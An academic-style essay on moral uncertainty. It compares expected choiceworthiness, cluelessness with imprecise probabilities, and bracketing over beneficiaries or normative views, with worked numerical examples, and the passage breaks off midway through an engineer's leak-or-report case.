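# The Units of Moral Uncertainty: Normative Views, Lexical Priorities and Empirical Possibilities

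## The decision problem and why it needs units

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what matters morally, rather than about what the world is like or what an action will cause. The two often occur together. A person choosing a charity may be unsure both whether its work will help anyone a century from now and how much people living then should count. Philosophers have proposed rules for choosing under moral uncertainty, and the best-known one is adapted from the standard rule for uncertainty about facts. It has difficulty when a view to which the person gives a lot of weight cannot rank the options. Several recent proposals set that part of the person's outlook aside and decide by the rest. This requires dividing the outlook into units, which are parts that a decision rule consults, weighs or sets aside as a whole. Writers disagree about which parts should count as units, and about whether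 any division is better justified than its rivals.

### Uncertainty about facts and about what matters

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of Alice, who has £20 to spend. She could eat at a pleasant restaurant or pay for four insecticide-treated bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Even if Alice knew every relevant fact about what the £20 could do, she might not know whether she may spend it on the meal, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

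The orthodox advice for uncertainty about facts is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives numbers to an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor can treat a minor skin complaint with a drug that will partly cure it, an outcome worth 90. Of two other drugs, one would cure the patient completely (worth 100) and one would kill him (worth −100), but she cannot tell which is which. Each of these has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, so she should prescribe the partial cure, even though she is certain that one of the other drugs would do better.

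Maximizing expected choiceworthiness carries the method over to morality. Under this theory, as Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, explains, people should handle moral uncertainty in the way that expected value theory handles uncertainty about facts. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a view supports an action. The person gives each view a weight, with the weights summing to 1, and computes for each action A

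EC(A) = w₁ × CW₁(A) + w₂ × CW₂(A) + …

where w₁ is the weight on the first view and CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of A on that view. The main attraction of the rule is its sensitivity to stakes. Suppose someone is 49 percent confident that the members of some animal species have moral standing, and could do something that slightly benefits a human being while harming those animals massively. A rule that simply follows the more probable view would permit the act. Expected choiceworthiness counts heavily against it, because so much is at stake if the less probable view is right.

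The sum makes sense only if the views measure choiceworthiness on a common scale, which is often unclear. A utilitarian and an absolutist disagree about killing one person to save five, and neither theory settles whether four extra deaths weigh more for the utilitarian than one killing does for the absolutist. Where two theories share no scale, MacAskill and colleagues recommend rescaling each theory's numbers to have the same variance, so that each theory influences the result in proportion to its weight. Dietrich and Jabarian (2021), in *Decision under normative uncertainty*, show that under both normative and empirical uncertainty, maximizing expected value has ex ante, ex post and hybrid versions, which can recommend different decisions unless a certain condition holds.

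MacAskill and colleagues confine their book to moral uncertainty and leave aside doubts about which theory of rational choice or of knowledge is correct. Anthony DiGiovanni, who has argued for taking ignorance of the far future seriously in decisions, uses the broader notion of a normative view, which combines a moral theory, principles for forming beliefs, and a decision theory, used together to compare actions given a person's information. This broader notion covers cases where two people share a moral theory and all their evidence but reach different verdicts because one insists on precise probabilities and the other thinks the evidence is too weak to support them.

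Some philosophers deny that moral uncertainty has any bearing on what a person ought to do. Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, argues that if it did, people convinced of a false moral view would be acting as they should, given their state of mind, and so would be blameless for the wrongs they do, which Harman denies. Harman uses two cases to contrast moral uncertainty with uncertainty about facts. Barbara has promised to practise her shooting but should hold her fire because she is 10 percent confident that a cleaner is behind the targets. Bob has promised to teach his daughter to drive, and he should do so even though he is 10 percent confident in a conservative outlook on which teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong.

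The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral decisions reports that many participants in the debate find Harman's position implausible, since people cannot easily find out which moral principles are true and have to decide somehow. A person who does what she believes to be right also deserves some credit. Harman's position would remove the problem of combining views, but it would not help someone whose options even the true moral theory could not rank.

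### Beliefs too vague for a single probability

Moral theories that count all the consequences of an action are especially exposed to this last possibility. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) compares two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children at an average cost of about $7,500 each. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bed nets, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that it does as much good as averting a young child's death for every $757 to $3,197 it spends. Judged by these direct effects, bed nets are clearly the better use of money. But saving lives also affects the size of future populations. There are reasons to expect either an increase or a decrease, and it is harder still to say whether an increase would be good. If such effects last for centuries, they could matter far more than the direct ones.

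The philosopher Hilary Greaves accepts that unknown effects cancel out in cases of what she calls simple cluelessness, where the evidence is symmetrical. Picking up a pen with the left hand rather than the right might, through a long chain of causes, lead to more typhoons over the next thousand years, but so might using the right hand, and Greaves thinks it reasonable to treat the two possibilities as equally likely. In complex cluelessness, the person has evidence pointing each way and no clear method of weighing it, as with the nets, so a probability of exactly one half would be as arbitrary as any other exact figure.

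Mogensen, building on Greaves, represents such beliefs by a set of probability distributions, called a representor, instead of a single distribution. An option then has a range of expected values, one for each distribution in the set. The philosopher James Joyce defends this approach by arguing that the proper response to ambiguous evidence is to "refrain from assigning precise probabilities at all". Elga quotes Joyce's rationale in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* but defends the opposite view.

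A person with a representor needs a new decision rule, because "choose the highest expected value" no longer picks out an option when different distributions give different options the highest expected value. Mogensen examines maximality, which rules out an option only if some other option has a higher expected value on every distribution in the representor. A comparison between options is determinate if it comes out the same on every distribution, and indeterminate otherwise. Mogensen concedes that, with three or more options, maximality can permit one that is not the best on any distribution. Some rival rules build in an aversion to ambiguity and so rank options that maximality leaves unranked. An advantage of maximality is that it does not add a preference between options that the person's beliefs do not rank.

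### Incomparable is not the same as equally good

In a hypothetical case, someone must choose between two actions, A and B. A is better by 10 points of value in the near term. In the far future, the expected difference between them ranges from −1000 (B is better) to +1000 (A is better), depending on which probability distribution is used. Modest vagueness in the probabilities is enough to produce this range. It arises, for example, if A would lead to either a gain or a loss of 10,000 points relative to B, and the probability of the gain lies anywhere between 45 and 55 percent.

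With the near-term advantage included, the total difference between A and B ranges from −990 to +1010. Some distributions favour A and others favour B, so maximality rules out neither. A view that combines impartial concern for all consequences, beliefs this vague and the maximality rule is a clueless view, on which the options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Changing any of these three components could restore a verdict. For instance, a single distribution with an expected far-future difference of zero would favour A by 10, and one with an expected far-future difference of −200 would favour B by 190.

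Incomparable options differ from equally good ones in how they respond to a slight improvement. If A and B were equally good, adding 5 points to A would make it the better choice. In the constructed case, adding 5 points only shifts the gap to a range from −985 to +1015, which still includes both negative and positive values. A would have to improve by more than 990 points to be determinately better.

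Philosophers use the same test, the small improvement argument, on choices that involve no uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with Joseph Raz's example of a choice between successful careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and slightly improving the legal career would not make it better than the musical one, as it would if the two were exactly equal. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) use a similar example with a lawyer and a poet, where the small improvement is an extra dollar of salary. They also warn that it is far from clear whether such incomplete preferences are rational.

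Philosophers explain these cases in different ways. Some, including John Broome, think that one of the ordinary relations (better, worse or equally good) holds between the careers, but that the words are too vague to fix which. Ruth Chang thinks that a fourth relation holds, which she calls "on a par". On her view, Mozart and Michelangelo are not equally creative and neither is more creative than the other, yet their creativity can be compared. The clueless view leaves less room for dispute on Mogensen's reading of maximality. When A has the higher expected value on one distribution and B has the higher expected value on another, it is false that the person prefers A and false that she prefers B, and she has no hidden ranking of the two to discover.

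### How one clueless view affects the whole outlook

Few people are certain of a single normative view. Suppose the person in the constructed case gives a weight of 0.9 to the clueless view and 0.1 to a near-term view, on which effects on the far future give no reason for or against an action. On the near-term view, A is better by exactly 10. Suppose also that both views measure choiceworthiness on the same scale. The person can then combine them by calculating the expected gap separately for each distribution in her representor. The lowest gap is 0.9 × (−990) + 0.1 × 10 = −890, and the highest is 0.9 × 1010 + 0.1 × 10 = +910.

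| | Weight | Lowest gap (A minus B) | Highest gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clueless view | 0.9 | −990 | +1010 |
| Near-term view | 0.1 | +10 | +10 |
| Expected gap | | −890 | +910 |

The combined range still includes both positive and negative values, so A and B are incomparable on the person's overall outlook, even though one of her views favours A and none favours B. If the clueless view has weight w, the lowest expected gap is 10 − 1000w, which is above zero only if w is below 0.01. On a common scale, a weight just above 1 percent on the clueless view is therefore enough to make A and B incomparable overall.

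MacAskill and colleagues call this kind of spread infectious incomparability. They are not much troubled by mild forms, on which options are only sometimes incomparable, since a person with some weight on such a view could still rank most of her options. They worry more about radical forms, and their example comes from values rather than vague beliefs. Someone is 99.99 percent certain of utilitarianism and puts the remaining 0.01 percent on a view that never compares one person's wellbeing with another's. On that view, an option is better only if it is better for some people and worse for no one. She can save a hundred lives, prevent a different person's headache, or do nothing. Under utilitarianism, these options are worth 1,000,000, 1 and 0.

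One natural way to include the second view in the calculation is to consider all its coherent completions, which are the ways of assigning numbers to the options that respect the few comparisons the view makes. One option ranks above another overall only if it has higher expected choiceworthiness on every completion. But the numbers can be arbitrarily large. One completion assigns a trillion to preventing the headache and 1 to saving the lives. Even multiplied by the view's weight of 0.0001, a trillion is still 100 million, so preventing the headache has by far the higher expected choiceworthiness on that completion. A view to which the person gives a weight of only one in ten thousand would therefore prevent her from ranking saving a hundred lives above preventing a headache.

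In reply, MacAskill and colleagues deny that the completions share a scale with utilitarianism. If comparisons fail throughout the second view, they see no reason to assume that it is comparable with other theories. They therefore equalise the variances, as they do for other theories without a common scale. The completion least favourable to saving the lives then assigns 1 to the headache and almost 0 to the lives, and utilitarianism does the reverse. The two gaps are equal and opposite, so the choice depends on the weights, and saving the lives wins on every completion.

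DiGiovanni objects, correctly, that the reply fails when the clueless view has high weight. If opposing gaps are equal in size, the view with more than half the weight prevails. When that is the clueless view, its completion most hostile to the other view outweighs that view. For A and B, we can apply the method without assuming a common scale by setting the size of each view's gap to 1. With a weight of 0.9 on the clueless view, a completion that favours B gives an expected gap of −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8 and one that favours A gives +1, so the comparison remains indeterminate.

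The method also seems unsuited to this case. Christian Tarsney pointed out to MacAskill and colleagues that two theories which both value pleasure seem to agree about how much it is worth, even if one of them adds a second value that is incomparable with it. They were not wholly convinced, but suggested that anyone who is could equalise variances between the incomparable values within a theory. The clueless and near-term views appear to overlap in this way, since both count the near-term advantage of A as 10. Treating them as having no common scale would ignore this agreement.

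Much therefore depends on how much weight a clueless view deserves. MacAskill and colleagues think radical incomparability is implausible but deserves some credence, and their example gives it very little. DiGiovanni thinks clueless views deserve a good deal of weight because there are strong arguments for each component: impartial concern for consequences, the refusal to invent exact probabilities, and maximality. Elga, however, rejects imprecise probabilities, and *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* argues that it is "wildly premature" to treat full-blown cluelessness as a settled conclusion when further inquiry might still make progress. Someone persuaded by these objections may be able to keep the weight low and rely on equal variances where the views share no scale, but anyone else needs a different way to decide.

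### What the parts of an outlook are

At first glance, the person in the constructed case should choose A, because the near-term view favours it and the clueless view gives no verdict against it. She could set the clueless view aside for this decision and act on what remains.

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness gives the same result however one divides an outlook into theories, because it sums over the whole outlook and the total doesn't depend on how the terms are grouped. The person could split her clueless view into ten variants with a weight of 0.09 each, all agreeing about A and B on every distribution, and the expected gap would still run from −890 to +910. Rules that decide by only part of an outlook may not have this stability. One example is My Favourite Theory, the rule of following whichever theory has the most weight, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on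 moral decisions criticises partly because its results depend on how one counts theories. If the clueless view is one theory with a weight of 0.9, it is the favourite and the person has no guidance. If it is counted as ten theories at 0.09 each, her beliefs and values are unchanged, but the near-term view becomes the favourite with 0.1 and she should do A.

Under My Favourite Theory, a person ignores every normative view but one. Newer proposals are less drastic. Under DiGiovanni's metanormative bracketing, she decides by the largest sets of normative views that can together compare the options. Under Kuutti Lappalainen's lexical filtering, she starts from her most important values and uses less important ones to narrow down the options that remain. Both proposals look for their units among her normative commitments. Because both involve deciding without some part of her outlook, they need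 an account of what its parts are, which a simple sum does not.

She could just as well try to divide her beliefs about the world. She would set aside the hypothesis that her actions have large effects on the far future and act on the hypothesis that their effects soon fade, in which case A is better by 10. The parity challenge is the objection that dividing normative space into units is no better justified than dividing empirical space this way. It is unrelated to Chang's relation of being on a par.

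## Taking normative views as the units

Metanormative bracketing adapts an earlier proposal that divides an action's consequences, rather than a person's normative commitments, into units. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) start from the common thought that, in cases like Mogensen's two charities, a donor who cannot tell how her donation will affect the far future should decide by the effects she can compare. DiGiovanni, one of the paper's four authors, turned to normative views partly because the best-motivated ways of dividing up consequences seemed to him to leave the donor without guidance.

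### Bracketing over beneficiaries

The paper's version of the charity case has three beneficiaries: a child whom bed nets would save from malaria, a child whose wish could come true, and future generations. Funding nets is worth 10 to the first child, and funding wishes is worth 1 to the second. Future generations get −100 if resources run out and 50 if they do not. The donor puts the probability of depletion at 0.3 if she funds wishes and anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 if she funds nets. The expected total for wishes is 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6, while the total for nets ranges from −60 to 15. Maximality permits either donation. If she leaves out future generations, funding nets is better, with a value of 10 compared with 1 for wishes.

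The paper offers two rules for what to leave out. Under bottom-up bracketing, the donor considers the beneficiaries one at a time, sets aside each one for whom the comparison is indeterminate, and adds up the welfare of the rest. Under top-down bracketing, she looks for groups of beneficiaries whose combined welfare she can compare between the options, and keeps the groups she cannot enlarge without losing the comparison. One option ranks above another if it is at least as good for every such group and better for at least one. Nets rank higher under both rules here, but the rules give different results in the following choice between C and D, where the probability of the event could be anything from 0 to 1.

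| | C, event | C, no event | D, event | D, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 11 | 20 | 20 |

C is better for person 1 whatever happens. For person 2, C is better only if the event has a probability above 2/3, and for person 3 only if it has a probability below 1/3, so both comparisons are indeterminate. Bottom-up bracketing drops persons 2 and 3 and selects C, even though D produces a larger total in either state. Top-down bracketing keeps all three people, because their combined welfare is comparable, and selects D. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down rule for this reason. They also reject the obvious repair of using the bottom-up rule only when the overall total is indeterminate. If a fourth person's prospects were vague enough to make the total indeterminate, the repaired rule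 would again ignore what persons 2 and 3 jointly stand to gain.

Impartial Partially (2026), in *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, defends choosing C. The essay, a pseudonymous entry in a competition for critiques of cluelessness, treats individual people as the basic source of altruistic reasons. Person 1 could object to D because of her own welfare, but given what the donor believes, neither of the others could object to C. Pooling people's welfare before comparing the options can also hide how each person fares. In an example from Shelly Kagan, there is exactly one person at every whole-number level of welfare, positive and negative. Raising everyone by 100 leaves the overall pattern unchanged, with one person still at every level, but makes every person much better off.

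Kagan's example is a good reason to keep track of who gets what. It is weaker support for choosing C, because each person in the line has a determinate gain, and nobody disputes that determinate gains count. The dispute is over whether indeterminate comparisons count for nothing when they would add up to something determinate. If the donor chooses D over C, one of persons 2 and 3 is certain to gain 20 and the other to lose 10. She doesn't know which will gain, but she knows that the gain is twice the loss.

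### Persons, moments or regions

Either rule needs an account of what the beneficiaries are. Kollin and colleagues use the word "beneficiary" loosely and suggest that the units might be short episodes in a person's life, which would let a donor set aside part of a life. They also suggest regions of space and time, which may be more suitable when nobody can identify the individuals who will live in the distant future.

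In *Bracketing cluelessness*, a post about the paper, Clifton (2025) treats this choice as a major difficulty. Small changes in the timing of conception change who is born, so many future people will exist only if the donor acts in a particular way. Suppose Ines might exist in the far future if the donor funds nets, and Omar might exist at the same place and time if she funds wishes. Each life would be worth 100, and not existing counts as 0. Given the relevant donation, each person's probability of existing is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8. Nets also have a near-term advantage of 10 for a child alive today.

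If the units are persons, nets are better for Ines by 20 to 80, and wishes are better for Omar by the same range. Nets are better for the child and Ines together by 30 to 90, while wishes are better for the child and Omar together by 10 to 70. For all three, the range runs from 50 in favour of wishes to 70 in favour of nets, so top-down bracketing has two conflicting groups and no verdict. Bottom-up bracketing has no verdict either, because it keeps all three people. If the units are regions, the same donations do get a verdict. Ines and Omar are in the same region, where the difference runs from 60 in favour of wishes to 60 in favour of nets, so the donor sets that region aside and nets win by 10.

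Regions therefore give more guidance, but as Clifton observes, they don't seem to matter morally in the way that people do. *Impartial Partially* would keep persons as the units and accept that there is sometimes no verdict. If many people would have reason to favour each option and nobody can weigh their reasons against each other, an impartial altruist should not favour either option. This is a fair reply to the charge that persons are the wrong unit, but it means that bracketing may often give the donor no guidance.

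DiGiovanni, one of the competition's judges, finds moments of a person's life more plausible than whole lives as the basic units. Toby Crisford raised an example in discussing the essay that shows how this choice could change which effects count. An action gives someone a tasty snack now, leaves broken glass that will probably injure a stranger in a hundred years, and has large, unpredictable effects on the long-term future. With whole lives as units, the stranger's injury may not count, because the unpredictable effects could make her life better or worse overall. Jim Buhler added that the eater's pleasure may not count either, since few people know how a snack will affect their welfare over a lifetime. With moments as units, the pleasure and the injury could both count, and the injury would presumably outweigh the pleasure.

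Mogensen doubts that even the choice of persons settles the matter. In the judges' comments, which Aldred and Tremlett published in *Results* (2026), he names whoever would be at level 20 under D "Twiggy". Twiggy is person 3 if the event happens and person 2 otherwise. Either way, Twiggy would be at 0 under C, so D is determinately better for Twiggy by 20. If we carry the example through, the remaining person gets 10 under C and 0 under D. Bottom-up bracketing now adds up three determinate comparisons and selects D by 20 to 11, the opposite of its earlier result. A defender could say that Twiggy is a role and not a person. This is convincing for people who are already alive and have names, but a donor thinking about the far future may be able to pick people out only by the roles they would fill.

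### Bracketing over normative views

In October 2025, DiGiovanni proposed applying the top-down rule to normative views instead of beneficiaries. The procedure runs as follows.

1. List the normative views that have some weight in the person's outlook. The weights may be her degrees of belief in rival views, or the importance of each view within a single pluralist outlook.
2. Choose a base rule, such as expected choiceworthiness, that can compare two options using any selection of these views.
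3. For each pair of options, find the bracket-sets, which are the selections of views on which the base rule can compare the two.
4. Keep the maximal bracket-sets, which are those that no larger bracket-set contains.
5. Check for bracketing dominance. One option bracketing-dominates another if every maximal bracket-set favours it.
6. Rule out every covered option. An option covers another if it bracketing-dominates that option and also bracketing-dominates everything that the other one does.

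A set is "maximal" here if no further view can join it without making the options incomparable, however few views it contains and however little weight they have. Impartial Partially questions this feature of the top-down rule for beneficiaries, where a set with one member can veto the verdict of a set containing almost everyone. The same question arises for a set of views with very little weight.

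In the constructed case from the previous section, the person gives 0.9 credence to a clueless view and 0.1 to a near-term view on which A is better by 10. The clueless view alone contributes a weighted gap of anywhere from −891 to +909, so it is not a bracket-set. The near-term view alone contributes 0.1 × 10 = +1, so it is a bracket-set. As before, the two views together leave A and B incomparable. The near-term view is therefore the only bracket-set, and so the maximal one, which means that A bracketing-dominates B. Since B dominates nothing, A also covers B, and the person should choose A.

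The verdict would be the same if the weight on the clueless view were 0.999 or 0.005. At 0.005 the reason would be different, because the lowest expected gap would be +5 and both views together would form the maximal bracket-set. This is a large improvement on expected choiceworthiness, under which a weight just above 0.01 on the clueless view removed the verdict.

Setting aside the clueless view doesn't guarantee that near-term considerations determine the choice. Suppose the person moves 0.02 of her weight from the near-term view to a view with precise beliefs, on which B is better by 190. The near-term view now contributes 0.08 × 10 = 0.8 for A, and the precise view contributes 0.02 × 190 = 3.8 for B. The maximal bracket-set contains both views and favours B by 3.

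DiGiovanni resists this kind of result, arguing that the two numbers may not belong on the same scale because the reasons for holding precise beliefs about the far future are too weak to give the precise view such high stakes. But weak reasons for a view normally justify giving it less weight, and its weight in the example is already only 0.02. He says his point holds even with the weights fixed, so he needs a further explanation of why weak reasons should also reduce the stakes.

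With three or more options, bracketing dominance can be cyclic, which may leave several options uncovered. DiGiovanni suggests scoring each of these by summing its margins against the others, with each margin calculated from the pair's maximal bracket-set. In his example, one option loses to a second by 0.006 and beats a third by about 990, so it gets the highest score. The scoring works only if every pair has a single maximal bracket-set that gives a numerical margin, and all the margins share a scale. Otherwise every uncovered option is permissible.

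### Why normative views?

Bracketing over beneficiaries was problematic because there were several plausible units, but DiGiovanni thinks the structure of the new problem points to just one. A person who is uncertain what matters is deciding between standards for comparing actions. She works out how each standard ranks the options, then combines the rankings into a decision. Normative views are standards of this kind, but beneficiaries and regions of spacetime are not.

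DiGiovanni uses this to block an attempt to bring cluelessness back in indirectly. Someone might object that B is better by 990 on one distribution in the representor, and that the person has no right to ignore such a strong reason for B. He replies that the distribution is only part of the clueless view, while the procedure applies to the view as a whole, which does not favour B. A separate view with that distribution as its precise belief would belong on the list, with whatever weight it deserves.

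As a description of how philosophers reason about moral uncertainty, this is accurate. Expected choiceworthiness, My Favourite Theory and the variance method all take a list of theories as their starting point. It is less clear that the description justifies deciding by some of the views and ignoring the rest. Suppose that a person's views share one scale and one precise probability distribution. Her expected choiceworthiness for A is then a double sum over views v and possible states of the world s, which she can calculate in either order:

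EC(A) = Σᵥ wᵥ Σₛ p(s) CWᵥ(A, s) = Σₛ p(s) Σᵥ wᵥ CWᵥ(A, s)

In the first version she finds a subtotal for each view, and in the second she finds one for each state by combining all her views within it. The total is the same, so the arithmetic is no reason to treat the subtotals for views as the real parts of her outlook. Bracketing requires such a reason, because it discards some subtotals and keeps others.

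A defender can argue that a normative view is meant to tell a person what to do given everything she believes, while a single state of the world is not meant to do that by itself. This seems right, and it explains why views are a natural starting point for a theory of normative uncertainty. But individual welfare is an equally natural starting point for consequentialist reasoning, and that did not settle whether to count by lives, moments or regions, or show that a donor may leave some of them out. The appeal to what views are for also does not settle where one view ends and another begins, which DiGiovanni leaves open.

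The appeal is also weaker if the weights are read as measuring importance within a pluralist outlook, rather than as degrees of belief in rival views. A pluralist accepts all of the views at once, so they are more like considerations that she has to balance, and it is harder to defend calling each one a complete standard for action. If the weights are degrees of belief, at most one view is correct, and each is a candidate for the whole truth about what to do.

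### No reason or an indeterminate reason

Even if views are the right units, DiGiovanni needs a further claim to justify setting the clueless view aside. He argues that a view which ranks neither option above the other does not "have a complaint" against choosing either, and so has no weight in the decision. On the rival reading, the clueless view does provide a reason, but one of indeterminate direction and strength. On the first reading, the near-term view's +1 decides the choice between A and B. On the second, the person choosing has to add that +1 to something between −891 and +909, and the options remain incomparable.

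The philosopher Brian Hedden defends the rival reading for choices that affect several people. He argues that if two options are on a par for one person, the reasons concerning her welfare do not exactly balance, so a small reason concerning someone else need not decide the choice. Kollin and colleagues quote his remark that "there was no tie to be broken" and reply that the objection begs the question, because it assumes one model of how reasons combine and bracketing is a proposal for a different one. They accept that they still have to justify their own model, which they do mainly by arguing that it gives sensible answers in cases of cluelessness.

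DiGiovanni was himself drawn to the rival reading earlier in 2025, when he was considering effects rather than views. Impartial Partially quotes him as writing that unknown effects give him some reasons for each option and that "it's indeterminate how to weigh these reasons up." His later position does not strictly contradict this. He holds that combining views is a different level of analysis from weighing considerations within a view, so reasons that are indeterminate at the lower level may amount to no reason at the higher one. But he says little about why the change of level should have this effect. The explanation matters because the same near-term advantage of 10 points, which is far too small to settle anything within the clueless view, settles the whole decision when it is counted again in the near-term view.

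Impartial Partially supports the "no reason" reading with a comparison. Suppose that saving a life now will lead to either an enormous benefit or an enormous harm, each with a well-justified probability of exactly one half. Hardly anyone would think that the possible harm makes saving the life less urgent. In both this case and the clueless one, the long-run effects favour neither option, so the essay argues that there are no grounds for treating the cases differently. The comparison supports this reading less than it seems to, because exact probabilities of one half produce a tie, and the dispute is about what to do when there is no tie.

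A more modest argument for choosing A doesn't depend on a claim about reasons. The clueless view includes maximality, which permits both A and B, while the near-term view requires A. Every view the person takes seriously therefore permits A, and one of them forbids B. She can accept this argument even if she thinks that the clueless view supplies an indeterminate reason, provided she also thinks that permissibility is what each view contributes to her decision.

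However, neither this argument nor the one about complaints fits the top-down procedure perfectly. As Impartial Partially points out, if a view with no complaint has no weight, the person should remove every such view before combining the others, which is the bottom-up rule. The top-down rule can bring these views back in. Suppose someone gives 0.4 to a view that counts only people, 0.4 to a view that counts only animals, and 0.2 to a view about keeping promises. An irrigation scheme would break a promise, which makes it worse by 3 on the last view. If the climate turns wet, the scheme is better for people by 10 and worse for animals by 8. If the climate turns dry, it is worse for people by 10 and better for animals by 12. The probability of a wet climate could be anything from 0 to 1.

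Having the scheme and not having it are incomparable on both the people view and the animal view, so under the bottom-up rule only the promise counts, and the person should reject the scheme. With all three views included, the scheme is better by 4 − 3.2 − 0.6 = 0.2 in a wet climate and by −4 + 4.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 in a dry one. The top-down rule therefore favours the scheme because it includes two views that, taken singly, give no reason against rejecting it. That may well be the better verdict, since the person's combined views favour the scheme in either climate. But if so, a view can have weight even when the options are incomparable on that view alone, and what matters is whether they can be compared on a set of views taken together.

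## Testing whether the division into views changes the verdict

Metanormative bracketing involves finding sets of views under which the options can be compared, so its verdict may depend on which views are listed. One can test for this by redescribing the same outlook with finer or coarser views, keeping the overall total the same, and checking whether the recommendation changes. If it does, anyone who follows the recommendation needs a reason to prefer one description to the other.

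### Counting theories

The test is older than bracketing, and a common objection to My Favourite Theory is that it fails the test. Suppose someone gives 40 percent of her credence to utilitarianism and 30 percent to each of two deontological theories, which forbid certain acts even when those acts would have the best consequences. Utilitarianism is her favourite. But if we count the two deontological theories as versions of a single theory, that theory has 60 percent and becomes her favourite, although her beliefs haven't changed.

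Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended the rule, proposed a criterion for counting theories, which Gustafsson (2022) restates in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*. A person should treat two theories as versions of the same theory if and only if she is certain she will never face a situation in which they prescribe different things. If the two deontological theories disagree only about promises to the dead, and she might one day make such a promise, they count as separate theories and utilitarianism remains her favourite.

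This criterion gives definite answers, but it oddly makes the number of views depend on which choices the person might face. If she became certain that she would never have to decide about a promise to the dead, the two theories would count as one. Her favourite would then switch from utilitarianism to deontology for all her choices, including those that have nothing to do with promises.

William MacAskill objects that the criterion divides some theories too finely. Prioritarianism, for example, is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and its versions differ in how quickly that importance falls as the recipient becomes better off. Suppose someone has 5 percent credence in utilitarianism and spreads the other 95 percent evenly over twenty versions of prioritarianism, giving each 4.75 percent. If the versions might disagree about some future choice, they count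 as twenty theories, and utilitarianism is the favourite. She should then follow utilitarianism even when all twenty versions agree that doing so is wrong.

Gustafsson replies that the objection must rest on one of two ideas. The first is that people should do whatever is most likely to be right. He and Torpman had already criticised this rule because it can lead someone through a series of choices that leaves her worse off by her own standards. The second is that the versions of prioritarianism belong together. In that case, he argues, there is a non-arbitrary way of dividing theories, and defenders of My Favourite Theory can adopt it. This second reply claims too much, because people can be confident that twenty versions of prioritarianism belong together without having a principle that also settles whether the two deontological theories do.

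Gustafsson now rejects My Favourite Theory for a reason that doesn't depend on how views are counted. Suppose a person divides her credence equally between two theories and knows that a new paper will soon raise her credence in one of them to 60 percent. She will then choose between an option worth 5 on the newly favoured theory and 1 on the other, and an option worth 4 on both. Under My Favourite Theory, she must take the first option whichever theory the paper favours. But whichever theory is true, there is only a 60 percent chance that the paper will favour it. On each theory, the expected value of following the rule is therefore 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while the second option is worth 4.

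Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, argued that the content of moral theories should determine how a person compares and combines them. In his variant of My Favourite Theory, she first groups the theories whose values she can compare by content, then follows the most plausible group. The two deontological theories would form a group with 60 percent of her credence if they were comparable with each other but not with utilitarianism. This way of counting is more principled, but it is little help to someone who can compare a clueless view with her other views, since combining those views made her options incomparable in the first place.

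### Doing without theories

In 2020, Jennifer Carr proposed that people divide their credence among hypotheses about how valuable their options are, instead of among moral theories, and then choose the option with the highest expected value. An option's true value is the one that the correct moral theory assigns to it. Because people don't have to list the theories, it no longer matters whether the two deontological theories are really one.

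Carr wanted to avoid comparing values across theories. Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty Without Unjustified Value Comparison*, argues that the problem of justifying such comparisons can remain even when nobody mentions a theory. In his example, a person is unsure whether to eat fish because he cannot decide between the philosophers W. D. Ross and Peter Singer. The person then finds a blog post in which Singer recommends maximizing one value function and an old manuscript in which Ross recommends maximizing another. He is now thinking about functions instead of theories, but he still has no reason to believe that the two functions measure value in the same unit.

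Aboodi contrasts him with Inti, whose uncertainty comes from her own conflicting intuitions. If animal suffering is negligible compared with human matters, she assigns a value of 1 to eating the fish and −1 to avoiding it. If animal suffering matters as much as human suffering, she assigns −6 to eating it and −1 to avoiding it. She gives the two hypotheses equal credence, so the expected values are −2.5 for eating and −1 for avoiding, and she should avoid the fish. Her comparison is justified because she constructed both hypotheses with one unit in mind, and Aboodi points out that it would be equally justified if she called them theories.

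Carr's proposal has a further drawback for someone with a clueless view. Because it solves the counting problem by adding up her whole outlook, A and B from the earlier choice would still be incomparable. She could try setting aside some of her hypotheses about value, but she would then have to decide what counts as one hypothesis.

### Elena's choice

Kuutti Lappalainen devised a case in which metanormative bracketing fails the test, and DiGiovanni included it in an appendix to *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025). Elena, an engineer, finds a dangerous flaw in a product. Leaking it to the press would have the best consequences, impartially considered, but loyalty favours reporting it internally. Elena can describe her outlook as two views or as four, all on a common scale where positive numbers favour leaking.

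| | Weight | Gap (leak minus report) | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two views** | | | |
| Slightly partial consequentialism | 0.6 | 45 to 200 | 27 to 120 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.4 | −70 | −28 |
| **Four views** | | | |
| Purely impartial consequentialism | 0.3 | 100 to 300 | 30 to 90 |
| Purely partial consequentialism | 0.3 | −10 to 100 | −3 to 30 |
| Virtue ethics, honesty first | 0.2 | −40 | −8 |
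| Virtue ethics, loyalty first | 0.2 | −100 | −20 |

The overall gap runs from −1 to 92 on either description, so the options are incomparable on the outlook as a whole. With two views, each is a maximal bracket-set by itself. Consequentialism favours leaking and virtue ethics favours reporting, so Elena may do either.

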